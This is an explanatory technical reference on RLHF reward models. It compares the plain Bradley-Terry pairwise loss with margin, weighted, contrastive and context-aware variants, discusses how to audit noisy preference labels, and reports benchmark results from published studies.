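# Contrastive, weighted and context-aware reward models compared with plain pairwise reward models in RLHF

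## How a plain pairwise reward model works and what the variants change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule but that people recognise when they see them, such as a helpful tone or a clear explanation. A separate reward model learns to predict these judgements. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, called the score. The language model then learns to write answers that score well.

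Most pairwise reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula from 1952, which in its plain form treats every judgement alike. Weighted variants change how much a given judgement counts, or how far apart the scores of the two responses must be. Contrastive variants add another comparison between examples, either while training the reward model or later, while training the language model. Context-aware variants give the reward model information that is not in the prompt.

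### The three training steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using a recipe that became standard. The first step was supervised fine-tuning. People wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them by ordinary next-word prediction.

The second step trains the reward model. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt, and labellers rank them. Each ranking is then split into preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts for this step. The reward model is itself a language model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned one with a small extra layer on top. In the common design, described in Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from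 Human Feedback*, this layer computes the score from the network's internal state at the last token of the answer.

The third step trains the language model, now called the policy, with reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

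The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, though. A policy that chases the score without restraint can reach a stage at which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, and this is what researchers call over-optimisation. To hold the policy back, the training objective subtracts a KL penalty:

maximise  E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL( policy ‖ starting model )

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer that the policy writes, r is the score and E is the average over many answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Lambert writes β for this strength, but we use λ because the strength of the contrastive loss is also written β.

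### From a preference to a loss

Nobody tells the reward model what the correct score of an answer is. The data record only which answer won. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two by assuming that the chance of a win depends on the difference between the scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),  where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The chosen answer is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap Δ, which equals the log odds of the choice. With a gap of 0, each answer has a 50% chance of winning, and with a gap of 2, the chosen answer should win about 88% of the time.

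Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

L = −log σ(Δ) = log( 1 + e^(−Δ) )

This loss appears in papers in either form. A plain pairwise reward model trains with this loss alone, weights every pair equally, and takes only the prompt and the answer as input.

The gradient shows what one pair does to the model. The derivative of L with respect to the gap is −σ(−Δ), so for the model's parameters θ

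∇L = −σ(−Δ) · [ ∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻) ]

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ. A training step moves the parameters so as to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The force of the push, σ(−Δ), is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong outcome. Three cases show the range:

| Reward gap Δ | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Size of gradient σ(−Δ) |
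|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |

The pair that the model ranks wrongly gets about six times as much weight in the gradient as the pair it already separates well, so even the plain loss emphasizes mistakes. This weighting doesn't separate the model's mistakes from the annotator's. A pair whose labels were swapped by accident gets just as much weight as a correctly labelled pair that the model ranks wrongly.

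When a pair has only one vote, the loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, so there is no finite best-fitting gap. If many people judged the same pair and three in four preferred the first answer, the best-fitting gap would be log 3, or about 1.1. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it doesn't fix their overall level. Suppose the model gives the chosen answer 3 and the rejected one 1. Adding 100 to both leaves the gap at 2, the loss at 0.127 and the gradient at 0.119. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so the loss doesn't ensure that an answer scoring 4 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 1 on another. Such a shift also doesn't change which policy is best in the third step, because it raises the expected reward on that prompt by the same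 amount whatever the policy writes. Large offsets can still make training in that step unstable, and Ouyang and colleagues shift the scores with a bias term before it starts.

### From taste tests to chatbots

In the review *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) explains that he came to the Bradley-Terry formula through sensory testing in food technology, where no natural measuring scale exists and tasters tire if they have to compare many samples at once. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model* cites Bradley and Terry's 1952 article in *Biometrika*. Bradley credits Ernst Zermelo with proposing the same model for chess in 1929.

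In the original version, every item has a positive "worth", and the probability that item i beats item j is i's worth divided by the sum of the two. A modern reward model's score is the logarithm of this worth. One of Bradley's examples is a taste test of four variations of a product, with 372 comparisons. The favourite had an estimated worth of 0.519 and the weakest 0.108, which gives the favourite an 83% chance of beating the weakest. It actually won 112 of their 140 comparisons, or 80%. The formula produces all six pairwise probabilities for the four items from three free parameters. Bradley found that the model usually fitted well in food and consumer testing. When it fitted poorly, one item often had a characteristic the others lacked, which may have influenced the judges.

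In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in exactly one pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with the public chatbot arena, where 130 language models had met in over 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. One comparison is too little to estimate a separate score for each answer, and answers that the policy has yet to write have no comparisons at all. The score can instead be computed from features of the answer, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that A. Springall worked out in 1973. A neural reward model does this with features that it learns from text, so its score for an answer depends largely on how similar answers fared elsewhere in the data. This lets it score answers with little or no comparison data of their own, but it can also spread an annotator habit,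 such as a liking for long answers, to prompts that no annotator saw.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the formula into deep reinforcement learning. Annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and said which clip they preferred. The reward model predicted a reward for each step, added these up to score the clip, and was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and pairs that the annotator could not compare were excluded. The agents learned novel behaviours, such as a backflip, from about an hour of human time.

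Ouyang and colleagues applied the same idea to written answers. Labellers preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model's answers to GPT-3's in about 85% of comparisons. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

Neither of these systems was entirely plain. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people make some errors however obvious the choice is. This assumption greatly reduces the influence of a label that contradicts a confident reward model. If the preferred option scores 5 points below the other, the gradient of the loss with respect to that gap has a magnitude of 0.99 under the plain loss, but about 0.11 under the 10% assumption. Ouyang and colleagues in effect gave each pair a weight. Their labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which yielded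 between 6 and 36 pairs. As Lambert recounts, they averaged the loss over all the pairs from a prompt so that long rankings would not dominate and the model would not overfit to single prompts.

### Learned preference rewards in 2026

RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work that follows a language model's initial training on web text. Lambert divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a program that compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution or runs the tests on a piece of code. This method needs no reward model, and Lambert says most of the recent innovation has been in this area. Developers still use learned preference rewards where no such check exists, for the style and manner of an answer and for open-ended requests.

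Verifiable rewards and preference reward models can be used in the same training run. DeepSeek R1, the model that made verifiable rewards popular, finished with a stage that combined automatic checks on reasoning problems with preference reward models for general behaviour. By 2026 several developers, including NVIDIA and DeepSeek, were training a set of specialist models, often with a lot of reinforcement learning, and then training one final model to learn from all of them. Developers of the leading closed systems have not published full recipes, so it is hard to say how much preference modelling they use. Reward models are also used outside reinforcement learning, to pick the best of several candidate answers or to filter data for further fine-tuning.

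A generative reward model is an alternative to the scalar reward model. It is a language model that receives the prompt, one or more answers and instructions on how to judge, then writes a verdict, often after an explanation. Anyone can change its criteria by editing the instructions, without retraining it, whereas a plain pairwise reward model's criteria are fixed in its parameters. Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to trail existing reward models on benchmarks designed to test reward models. He gives no figures, and the field moves fast, so it is better to test the claim on current models than to rely on it.

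### What the plain model takes for granted

Suppose an annotator reads two answers to the question of why the sky is blue, and prefers the one that uses an everyday comparison to the one that explains how scattering depends on wavelength. The plain pairwise reward model needs four assumptions to learn scores from this choice.

A plain pairwise reward model assumes that each answer to a given prompt has one fixed utility. In Sun and colleagues' account, all annotators perceive the same underlying value, but each adds a personal bias and then picks whichever answer comes out higher, so disagreement in the data comes only from the biases. The fixed utilities also rule out circular preferences. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C.

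The second assumption behind the formula is that the noise, meaning the difference between an annotator's two biases, has a logistic distribution. Assuming a normal distribution instead gives the rival model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. The choice matters little in practice, because Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results, and Sun and colleagues argue that only the order of the scores matters for picking good answers. The formula also assumes that the noise has the same spread for every annotator and every question, which is more doubtful. The same error curve applies to an expert and a tired contractor, and to a question about the sky and a dispute over a legal clause.

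All pairs also count equally. Each pair has one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected, whether the annotator found the chosen answer slightly better or the rejected one useless. Lambert notes that developers commonly discard the strength of the preference even when annotators rated it on a scale.

Finally, the prompt and the answer have to contain everything that bears on the choice. In the example, a child would want the first answer and a physics student the second, but r(x, y) has no input for the person asking. The same problem appears in Bradley and Terry's 1952 article, where two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. Each diet was in ten comparisons per judge, and the first judge chose diet 1 once while the second chose it seven times. In the pooled data the three diets looked much alike, with a chi-square of 1.07 on 2 degrees of freedom, but an analysis that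 kept the judges separate gave 9.58 on 4, just past the usual 5% threshold. With so few tastings, this is only an illustration of how a single set of scores can hide two people's opposed preferences. On a larger scale, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

### One loss that covers the variants

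A single formula can hold most of the changes that researchers have made to the plain model. It is this reference's own summary and comes from no single paper:

L = −w · log σ( r(x, z, y⁺) − r(x, z, y⁻) − m ) + β · L_con

| Symbol | In the plain model | What a change to it does |
|---|---|---|
| w, the pair weight | 1 | Makes one pair count for more or less than another |
| m, the margin | 0 | Demands a larger reward gap before the loss becomes small |
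| z, the context | absent | Lets the same answer to the same prompt score differently in different circumstances |
| β, the strength of the contrastive loss L_con | 0 | Adds a loss on the network's internal representations |

Margins and weights can both make a pair matter more, but they change the gradient differently. With a weight w and a margin m, the force of a pair is w · σ(m − Δ), where Δ is the reward gap. A weight of 2 doubles the force of every pair, so the well-separated pair from before, with its gap of 2, goes from 0.119 to 0.238. A margin of 1 instead raises that pair's force to 0.269, more than twice the original. For the pair that the model ranks the wrong way round, with a gap of −1, the same margin raises the force only from 0.731 to 0.881. A margin therefore strengthens the force proportionally more for pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and keeps pushing them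 apart.

Adding a context z makes the score depend on z as well, but the loss keeps the same form. The context might be a written criterion, a scenario or a user profile. In the blue sky example, z could be the fact that the reader is ten years old, and the two annotators who disagreed would no longer be contradicting each other.

"Contrastive" has three meanings here. Lambert applies it to the Bradley-Terry loss itself, because that loss compares two examples. It has a narrower meaning in L_con, an added loss that pulls matching internal representations together and pushes others apart. A contrastive reward is computed at the third step and is not part of the formula. The trainer subtracts the score of baseline answers to the same prompt from the reward before the policy learns from it.

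None of these changes fixes the absolute level of the scores, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt (or, with z, for a prompt and context) still has no effect on the loss. But the variants do give different losses for the same scores. At a score gap of 2, adding a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.313, although the model ranks the pair as before. Comparing the training losses of two variants therefore doesn't show which ranks answers better.

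A single training run can use the plain loss for some pairs and add a margin for others. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which introduced a collection of model answers scored by AI feedback, describes a reward model trained this way on several datasets. For datasets with scores, the margin was the absolute difference between the two answers' scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 because the datasets used different scales. The margin was 0 for datasets that had only rankings, which leaves the plain loss. Computing this kind of margin requires ratings, just as weighting by reliability requires some evidence about the annotators and using z requires a record of the circumstances in which they chose.

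## Examining the preference data before choosing a variant

A preference pair records which answer was preferred, but not why. Margins, weights and added context address different faults in the data, so a developer needs to know which faults a dataset has before choosing a method.

Suppose an annotator chose a short answer over a long one. If the long answer was better and the annotator misread it or clicked the wrong button, the label is wrong. If the answers were about equally good, the pair is a near tie and the choice was close to random. If the short answer was far better, the label is right, but the dataset omits how strong the preference was. And if the annotator wanted something to read on a phone and nobody recorded this, the choice depended on hidden context.

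The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also separates mistakes from differences in what users want. Mistakes need not be random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for changes in a rater's state during annotation. These changes may distort labels systematically, and collecting more pairs under the same conditions wouldn't average out the resulting errors.

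### What agreement rates leave open

The quickest check is to count how often two people choose the same answer. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) cites average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6 ± 1.5% among the labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT.

Distinguishing annotator mistakes, ties and differing preferences requires information about individual pairs, because any of the three could produce these agreement rates. Suppose every pair has a correct answer and each annotator independently gets a fraction e of them wrong. Two annotators then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 72.6% agreement implies an error rate of about 16%, and 63% implies about 25%. But agreement would also be 72.6% if nobody made mistakes and about 55% of the pairs were exact ties that people settled at random, or if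 about one annotator in six consistently wanted the opposite kind of answer.

### Estimating preference strength with ten reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues, at Fudan University and the company Hikvision, estimated the strength of each preference from the labels alone. They used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of about 170,000 comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and held out a tenth of it for validation. On the rest they trained ten reward models, all built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, showing each model the same pairs in a different random order. Each model m gives a pair i its own reward gap Δᵢₘ, and the ten gaps yield a mean and a standard deviation:

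μᵢ = (1/10) · Σₘ Δᵢₘ,  σᵢ = √( (1/10) · Σₘ (Δᵢₘ − μᵢ)² )

The mean μᵢ is the estimated preference strength. The standard deviation σᵢ, or spread, measures how much the estimate depends on the order of training. Three of their examples show the range:

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | A remark that this is a tough one | A paragraph of study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
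| Help with an outdoor running routine | A question about the kind of running | A question about the kind of program | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | A refusal | An address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of −5.86 gives the recorded choice a probability of about 0.3%, which is consistent with a wrong label. The running pair looks like a true tie, since its mean is almost zero and the ten models barely differ. A mean near zero with a large spread would be harder to interpret, because the models might prefer different responses.

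About 25% of the training pairs had a negative mean, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues sorted the pairs by mean and divided them into 20 groups, the spread was lowest in the middle groups and rose towards both ends. A large spread therefore doesn't by itself show that a label is wrong, because pairs with very clear preferences also have a large spread.

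To check the estimates, they scored the held-out pairs, sorted them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest means, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest means. This strongly supports the method at the extremes, but 500 pairs are only about 3% of the validation set, so the result doesn't show that a quarter of HH-RLHF has wrong labels.

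Wang, Zheng and colleagues also split the training set into tenths by mean and trained a new reward model on each. The models from the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and those from the next two were about 50% accurate. The other six did far better, although the model from the highest tenth was not the best. Its training loss fell quickly towards zero, which they attributed to the model learning surface patterns.

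Part of this result follows from how the pairs were sorted. In the lowest tenth, the ensemble scores the rejected answer higher, so a model trained on those pairs learns roughly the reverse of the ensemble's ranking. Since the ensemble does better than chance on held-out pairs, the reverse will do worse than chance, whether the labels in that tenth were mistaken or came from people who wanted something different.

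### Asking annotators for preference strength

A developer who is still collecting data can ask annotators how much better the preferred answer is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA did this with annotators from the contractor Scale AI. Three to five people judged each pair independently. They could call either answer slightly better, better or much better, which gives six grades from −3 to 3. The scale had no zero for ties because the team wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. A seventh option, "neither response is valid", covered pairs in which both answers were too poor to compare.

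Written guidelines ranked following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. An answer could be "slightly better" only if both answers did equally well on instructions and correctness, while a correct answer was "much better" than an incorrect one. A high grade in this dataset often marks a factual error or an ignored instruction in the worse answer, so it needn't reflect how strongly the annotator felt.

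To combine the votes, the team kept the three most similar ones for each pair, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. They removed the 10% of pairs whose three remaining votes spanned more than two points. For example, votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. They dropped a further 22% as undecided because the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

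Weighted kappa measures agreement between annotators and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It rose from 0.489 for the raw votes to 0.843 after the filter on spread, and to 0.878 after the undecided pairs were also removed. Some rise was certain because the filters remove disagreement. Since 0.878 describes only the consistency of the remaining pairs, 0.489 is a better guide to how far annotators would agree on the strength of a new preference.

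The discarded pairs are useful for diagnosis. When three votes span no more than two points, their average can round to zero only if all three are "slightly better" votes that don't all favor the same answer. The 22% are therefore near ties almost by definition. In the 10% with widely spread votes, some people saw a clear winner but disagreed about which answer it was. Wrong labels and hidden context are both plausible explanations, and a developer who deletes these pairs without reading them can't check for either.

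Direct comparison also revealed differences that separate ratings did not. The same annotators had rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale, and the difference between two ratings correlated strongly with the stated preference (0.90). But 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings had a consistent winner. The second answer won slightly more often than the first (41.6% against 36.5%). Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or annotators may have favoured the answer they read last.

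### When a correct label looks wrong

The ensemble of reward models is trained on the same labels it is used to check. Suppose the longer answer is usually better in a dataset, but in a few pairs it contains a subtle factual error and a careful annotator chose the shorter one. All ten models may learn to favour length and give these few pairs a negative mean, which wrongly suggests that their labels are incorrect. Shuffling the training order won't help, because every model still trains on the same pairs. The spread may even be small, which makes the wrong result look reliable.

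Length is a realistic example. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports training Bradley-Terry reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The correlation between score and length was 0.16 with clean labels. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it was 0.39, so the models were still ordering answers partly by length. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap for a model with 86 million parameters, but a model with 2 billion needed about 33%. The size of a gap depends on the model and on the noise in the whole dataset, so a fixed cut-off such as "below 1 is ambiguous" won't carry over from one ensemble to another.

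The models can also miss wrong labels, because each has trained on the pair it scores, which pushes the gap between the two responses' scores towards the recorded label. A developer can avoid this by splitting the data into parts and scoring each part with models trained on the others. This keeps memorised labels from affecting the scores, but a bias that runs through the whole dataset would still affect them.

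Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, including an ensemble of eight reward models trained on the dataset itself. For each method, they trained a policy on the cleaned data with direct preference optimisation, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. They then scored the policy with a reward model that had no part in the cleaning. Removing the pairs with the smallest mean gaps raised the average score from 6.00 to 6.33 on HH-RLHF but lowered it from 4.11 to 3.89 on UltraFeedback. Removing pairs by majority vote of six public reward models, none trained for this purpose on the dataset being cleaned, gave 7.29 on HH-RLHF and 4.25 on UltraFeedback. This method had the best average score on all four datasets.

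This favours judges from outside the dataset, though the evidence is imperfect. On UltraFeedback, GPT-4o rated the policy trained on ensemble-cleaned data at least equal to the one trained on uncleaned data in 68% of cases, compared with 65% when the majority vote did the cleaning. Yeh and Li also read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that the majority vote had flagged. Many had vague or incomplete prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data, and some had correct labels. They had no verified labels, so they couldn't measure how many sound pairs each method flags by mistake.

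### Audits with evidence from outside the label

An audit of preference strength can avoid circularity by withholding one annotator's vote. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes such a test on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with graded preferences. The test takes pairs with at least three annotators, withholds one vote and keeps the pair if all the other annotators favour the same answer. It then measures whether the withheld vote is more likely to match when the others' preference is stronger. An audit that reuses the votes that formed the label proves nothing, because agreement is then 100% at every strength. Even with a vote withheld, the test doesn't show whether a strong rating reflects a larger difference in quality or just less noise in the judgement.

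*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find wrong labels in datasets that have only one vote per pair. For each pair, the method finds the 15 others with the most similar prompts. Given both answers, a language model estimates the probability of the annotator's choice, first without examples and then with one of the similar pairs and its label as an example. The method flags a pair if the examples make the recorded choice much less likely, because its label then conflicts with how annotators judged similar prompts. It also flags pairs at the opposite extreme, where the recorded choice was very unlikely without examples and the examples raise its probability. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compares each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicts it most, and decides which labels are wrong.

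On HH-RLHF, Gemini found errors in 32.4% of the flagged pairs, more than double the 14.9% in a random sample. But about two-thirds of the flagged pairs passed the check, so a developer who deleted every flagged pair would mostly be deleting sound ones. Song and colleagues also exempt the 1.5% of prompts with the fewest close matches in the data, since an unusual prompt can look inconsistent only because nothing else resembles it.

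Song and colleagues tried to separate wrong labels from merely hard pairs by training a policy on the data. Early in training, the losses of the different groups were almost the same, so difficulty alone didn't distinguish them. They then compared each pair's gradient with the direction in which training later moved the model. Training moved the model against 56.7% of the pairs with confirmed errors, 44.9% of the flagged pairs that Gemini had cleared and 37.0% of a clean comparison group. By the end, the model ranked the recorded winner higher in only 41% of the pairs with confirmed errors, compared with 71% of the clean ones. These results fit wrong labels well, but a consistent minority preference would also conflict with the majority, so the test can't rule out hidden context.

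Automatic judges also disagree with one another. Song and colleagues had models from Google, Meta and Anthropic re-examine the pairs flagged in the HH-RLHF test set, and all three agreed on only 48% of them. On its own, Gemini had confirmed 191 labeling errors, but all three models confirmed only 38 of these. The models differed mainly in how readily they marked a label as wrong.

Estimates of total noise vary just as much. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts it at 39% for HH-RLHF, far above Gemini's 14.9% in the random sample. The same method gives 48% for SHP, a collection of online forum responses, but 3.6% for HelpSteer and 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF. These estimates may help to rank datasets by how urgently they need inspection, but they are a poor basis for deciding what share of labels to change.

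### Relabelling a sample with stated criteria

People can resolve cases where the scores are inconclusive, provided they know what they are judging. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a suitable procedure. Annotators see the prompt, a reference answer, a short criterion and two anonymous answers, but no model names or automatic scores. They choose one answer, a tie, or "both bad / cannot judge". They judge correctness first, and consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the answers are otherwise equal.

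A developer can adapt this into a test for hidden context. The following design is a suggestion, not an established protocol. The developer could draw perhaps 200 pairs with negative means and another 200 at random from the rest, then hide the old labels and the ensemble's scores from the annotators. One group of at least three annotators would judge each pair with no stated criterion, and other groups would judge the same pairs under different criteria, such as "best for a beginner" and "most complete". The random sample helps estimate how many faults the ensemble missed. With 200 pairs, an observed fault rate of 25% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

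If the new annotators agree and reject the old label under every reasonable criterion, the label is probably wrong. If they disagree when given no criterion, agree when given one, and pick a different winner when the criterion changes, the original choice probably depended on hidden context. If they still disagree under a single clear criterion, the two responses are probably nearly tied. If they support the old label despite a negative mean, the pair is probably hard but correctly labeled, and it may be among the most useful in the dataset.

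Agreement under a criterion doesn't prove that the original annotators used it, but the old labels give some evidence. If "best for a beginner" reproduces nearly all the choices in one batch and "most complete" reproduces only half, the first is the better guess for that batch. A criterion can also create agreement. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines instructed annotators to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied answers, which turns a tie into a consistent vote for brevity. HH-RLHF is an obvious place to try the test because it combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. A refusal may be more harmless but less helpful than the other answer, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues suspected that the two goals interfere in training.

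The results of the audit point to different changes in training:

| Finding | Evidence for it | Candidate remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Clearly negative mean, and new annotators reject the label under every reasonable criterion | Correct, soften or remove the label, or lower the pair weight |
| Near tie | Mean near zero with a small spread; ties or split votes even under one criterion | Lower the pair weight, or drop the pair |
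| Unequal preference strength | Correct labels, but graded votes range from slight to strong | A margin or pair weight that grows with preference strength |
| Hidden context | Split votes without a criterion; the winner changes with the criterion | Record the context and give it to the reward model, or model several preferences if nobody can recover it |
| Hard but correct pair | Negative mean, but new annotators confirm the label | Keep the pair at full weight and collect more like it |
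| Unusable pair | Vague prompt, or two answers too poor to compare | Remove the pair |

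## Using how strongly one answer is preferred

When an audit finds correct labels but preferences that range from slight to strong, a developer can put that strength into the loss. Let m be the preference strength of a pair, for example 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". One option subtracts m from the reward gap Δ, and the other multiplies the whole loss by m:

margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

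scaled loss = −m · log σ(Δ)

Meta's Llama 2 team introduced the margin loss for reward models in 2023. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues proposed the scaled loss in 2024 and tested both losses on the same pairs from their graded dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference.

### How each loss treats a pair

The two losses differ most at the extremes. The table shows a pair that annotators graded "much better" (m = 3) at four stages of learning. "Force" is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap.

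| Reward gap Δ | Plain force | Margin loss | Margin force | Scaled loss | Scaled force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.146 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.127 | 0.88 | 0.940 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 4.018 | 0.98 | 3.940 | 2.19 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 6.002 | 1.00 | 9.146 | 2.86 |

At a gap of 3, the model already ranks the pair correctly and with confidence. The margin loss still applies a force of 0.5, about ten times the plain loss's force, because the gap has only just reached the margin. The scaled loss applies a force of 0.14, which has little effect on the pair. At a gap of −3, the margin adds almost nothing to the plain force, whereas the scaled loss triples it.

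The margin loss can be written as log(1 + e^m · e^(−Δ)), where m is the margin and Δ is the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers. When Δ is large and positive, the loss is close to e^m · e^(−Δ), so a margin of 3 acts like a pair weight of about 20. When Δ is large and negative, the slope of the loss with respect to Δ is close to −1 whatever the margin.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues worry that the high margin loss on correctly ranked pairs could pull the model away from correct predictions. The gradient on such a pair still pushes its two scores further apart, so it can't directly reverse that pair's ranking. The harm is more likely to be indirect, because all pairs share the same parameters and a step that widens the gap on an easy pair may disturb a harder one.

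They also expect the scaled loss to resist annotation errors better, since people make more mistakes when two answers are close, and close pairs get the smallest weight. This holds for errors of judgement but not for careless clicks on the wrong side of the scale, because a reversed "much better" label counts three times.

### What happens to the meaning of a score

Under the plain loss, a reward gap estimates log odds, so it settles at log 3, or 1.10, when 75% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Suppose each vote enters the loss with the same weight w, whichever answer it favours. With g for A's score minus B's, the average loss is

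w · [ −0.75 · log σ(g) − 0.25 · log σ(−g) ]

The derivative is w · [σ(g) − 0.75], which is zero at g = 1.10 for any w. The weight only determines how much this pair matters when the model can't fit every pair at once.

A margin of 1 on every vote gives a different answer. The average loss becomes

−0.75 · log σ(g − 1) − 0.25 · log σ(−g − 1)

and its derivative is zero when 0.75 · σ(1 − g) = 0.25 · σ(1 + g). Substituting u for e^g turns this into u² − 2e·u − 3 = 0, so u = e + √(e² + 3) ≈ 5.94 and g ≈ 1.78. Anyone who reads that gap as log odds will conclude that 86% of people prefer A, when 75% do. With a margin of 3 the gap grows to 3.69, or 98%. The ranking survives, since an even split still gives a gap of 0 and the majority's answer always comes out ahead.

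Inflated score gaps don't affect which of several answers to one prompt is picked as best, but they do affect policy training, where the KL penalty is subtracted from the score. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty strength λ, so a developer who adds a margin should tune λ again.

So far each vote has carried the same strength. In graded data the strength belongs to the individual label, and then weights tilt the result as well. Suppose the 75% find A slightly better (weight 1) and the 25% find B much better (weight 3). The best gap under the scaled loss is

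g = log( (0.75 × 1) / (0.25 × 3) ) = 0

and a three-to-one majority looks like a tie. With the grades the other way round the gap is log 9, or 2.20. Margins of 1 and 3 tilt the first case far less, leaving the gap at 1.71. Few datasets hold several separate votes on one pair, but the same arithmetic applies to groups of similar pairs that the model can't tell apart.

This tilt toward strong preferences may be desirable. If a quarter of annotators noticed a dangerous error that the rest missed, their strong objection probably should count for more. But the score then estimates a vote weighted by strength of preference rather than the chance that a person picks A.

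### The test on HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 graded pairs and scored them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The overall score is the mean accuracy over four categories. Three of these are "hard chat", which pairs great answers with merely good ones; "safety", which pairs refusals of unsafe requests with answers that comply; and "reasoning", which pairs correct maths and code with incorrect versions.

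They also tried starting pairwise training from a regression model trained to predict each answer's helpfulness rating, from 0 to 4, by minimising squared error.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
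| Regression, then plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression, then margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The scaled loss had the highest overall score from both starting points. When the reward model was trained from scratch, the scaled loss raised the hard chat score from 80.3 to 83.5 but lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 96.0. The margin loss tied with the plain loss overall, scoring 4.1 points higher on safety and 3.1 points lower on reasoning. On these figures, a developer whose policy will mostly write code has little reason to switch from the plain loss.

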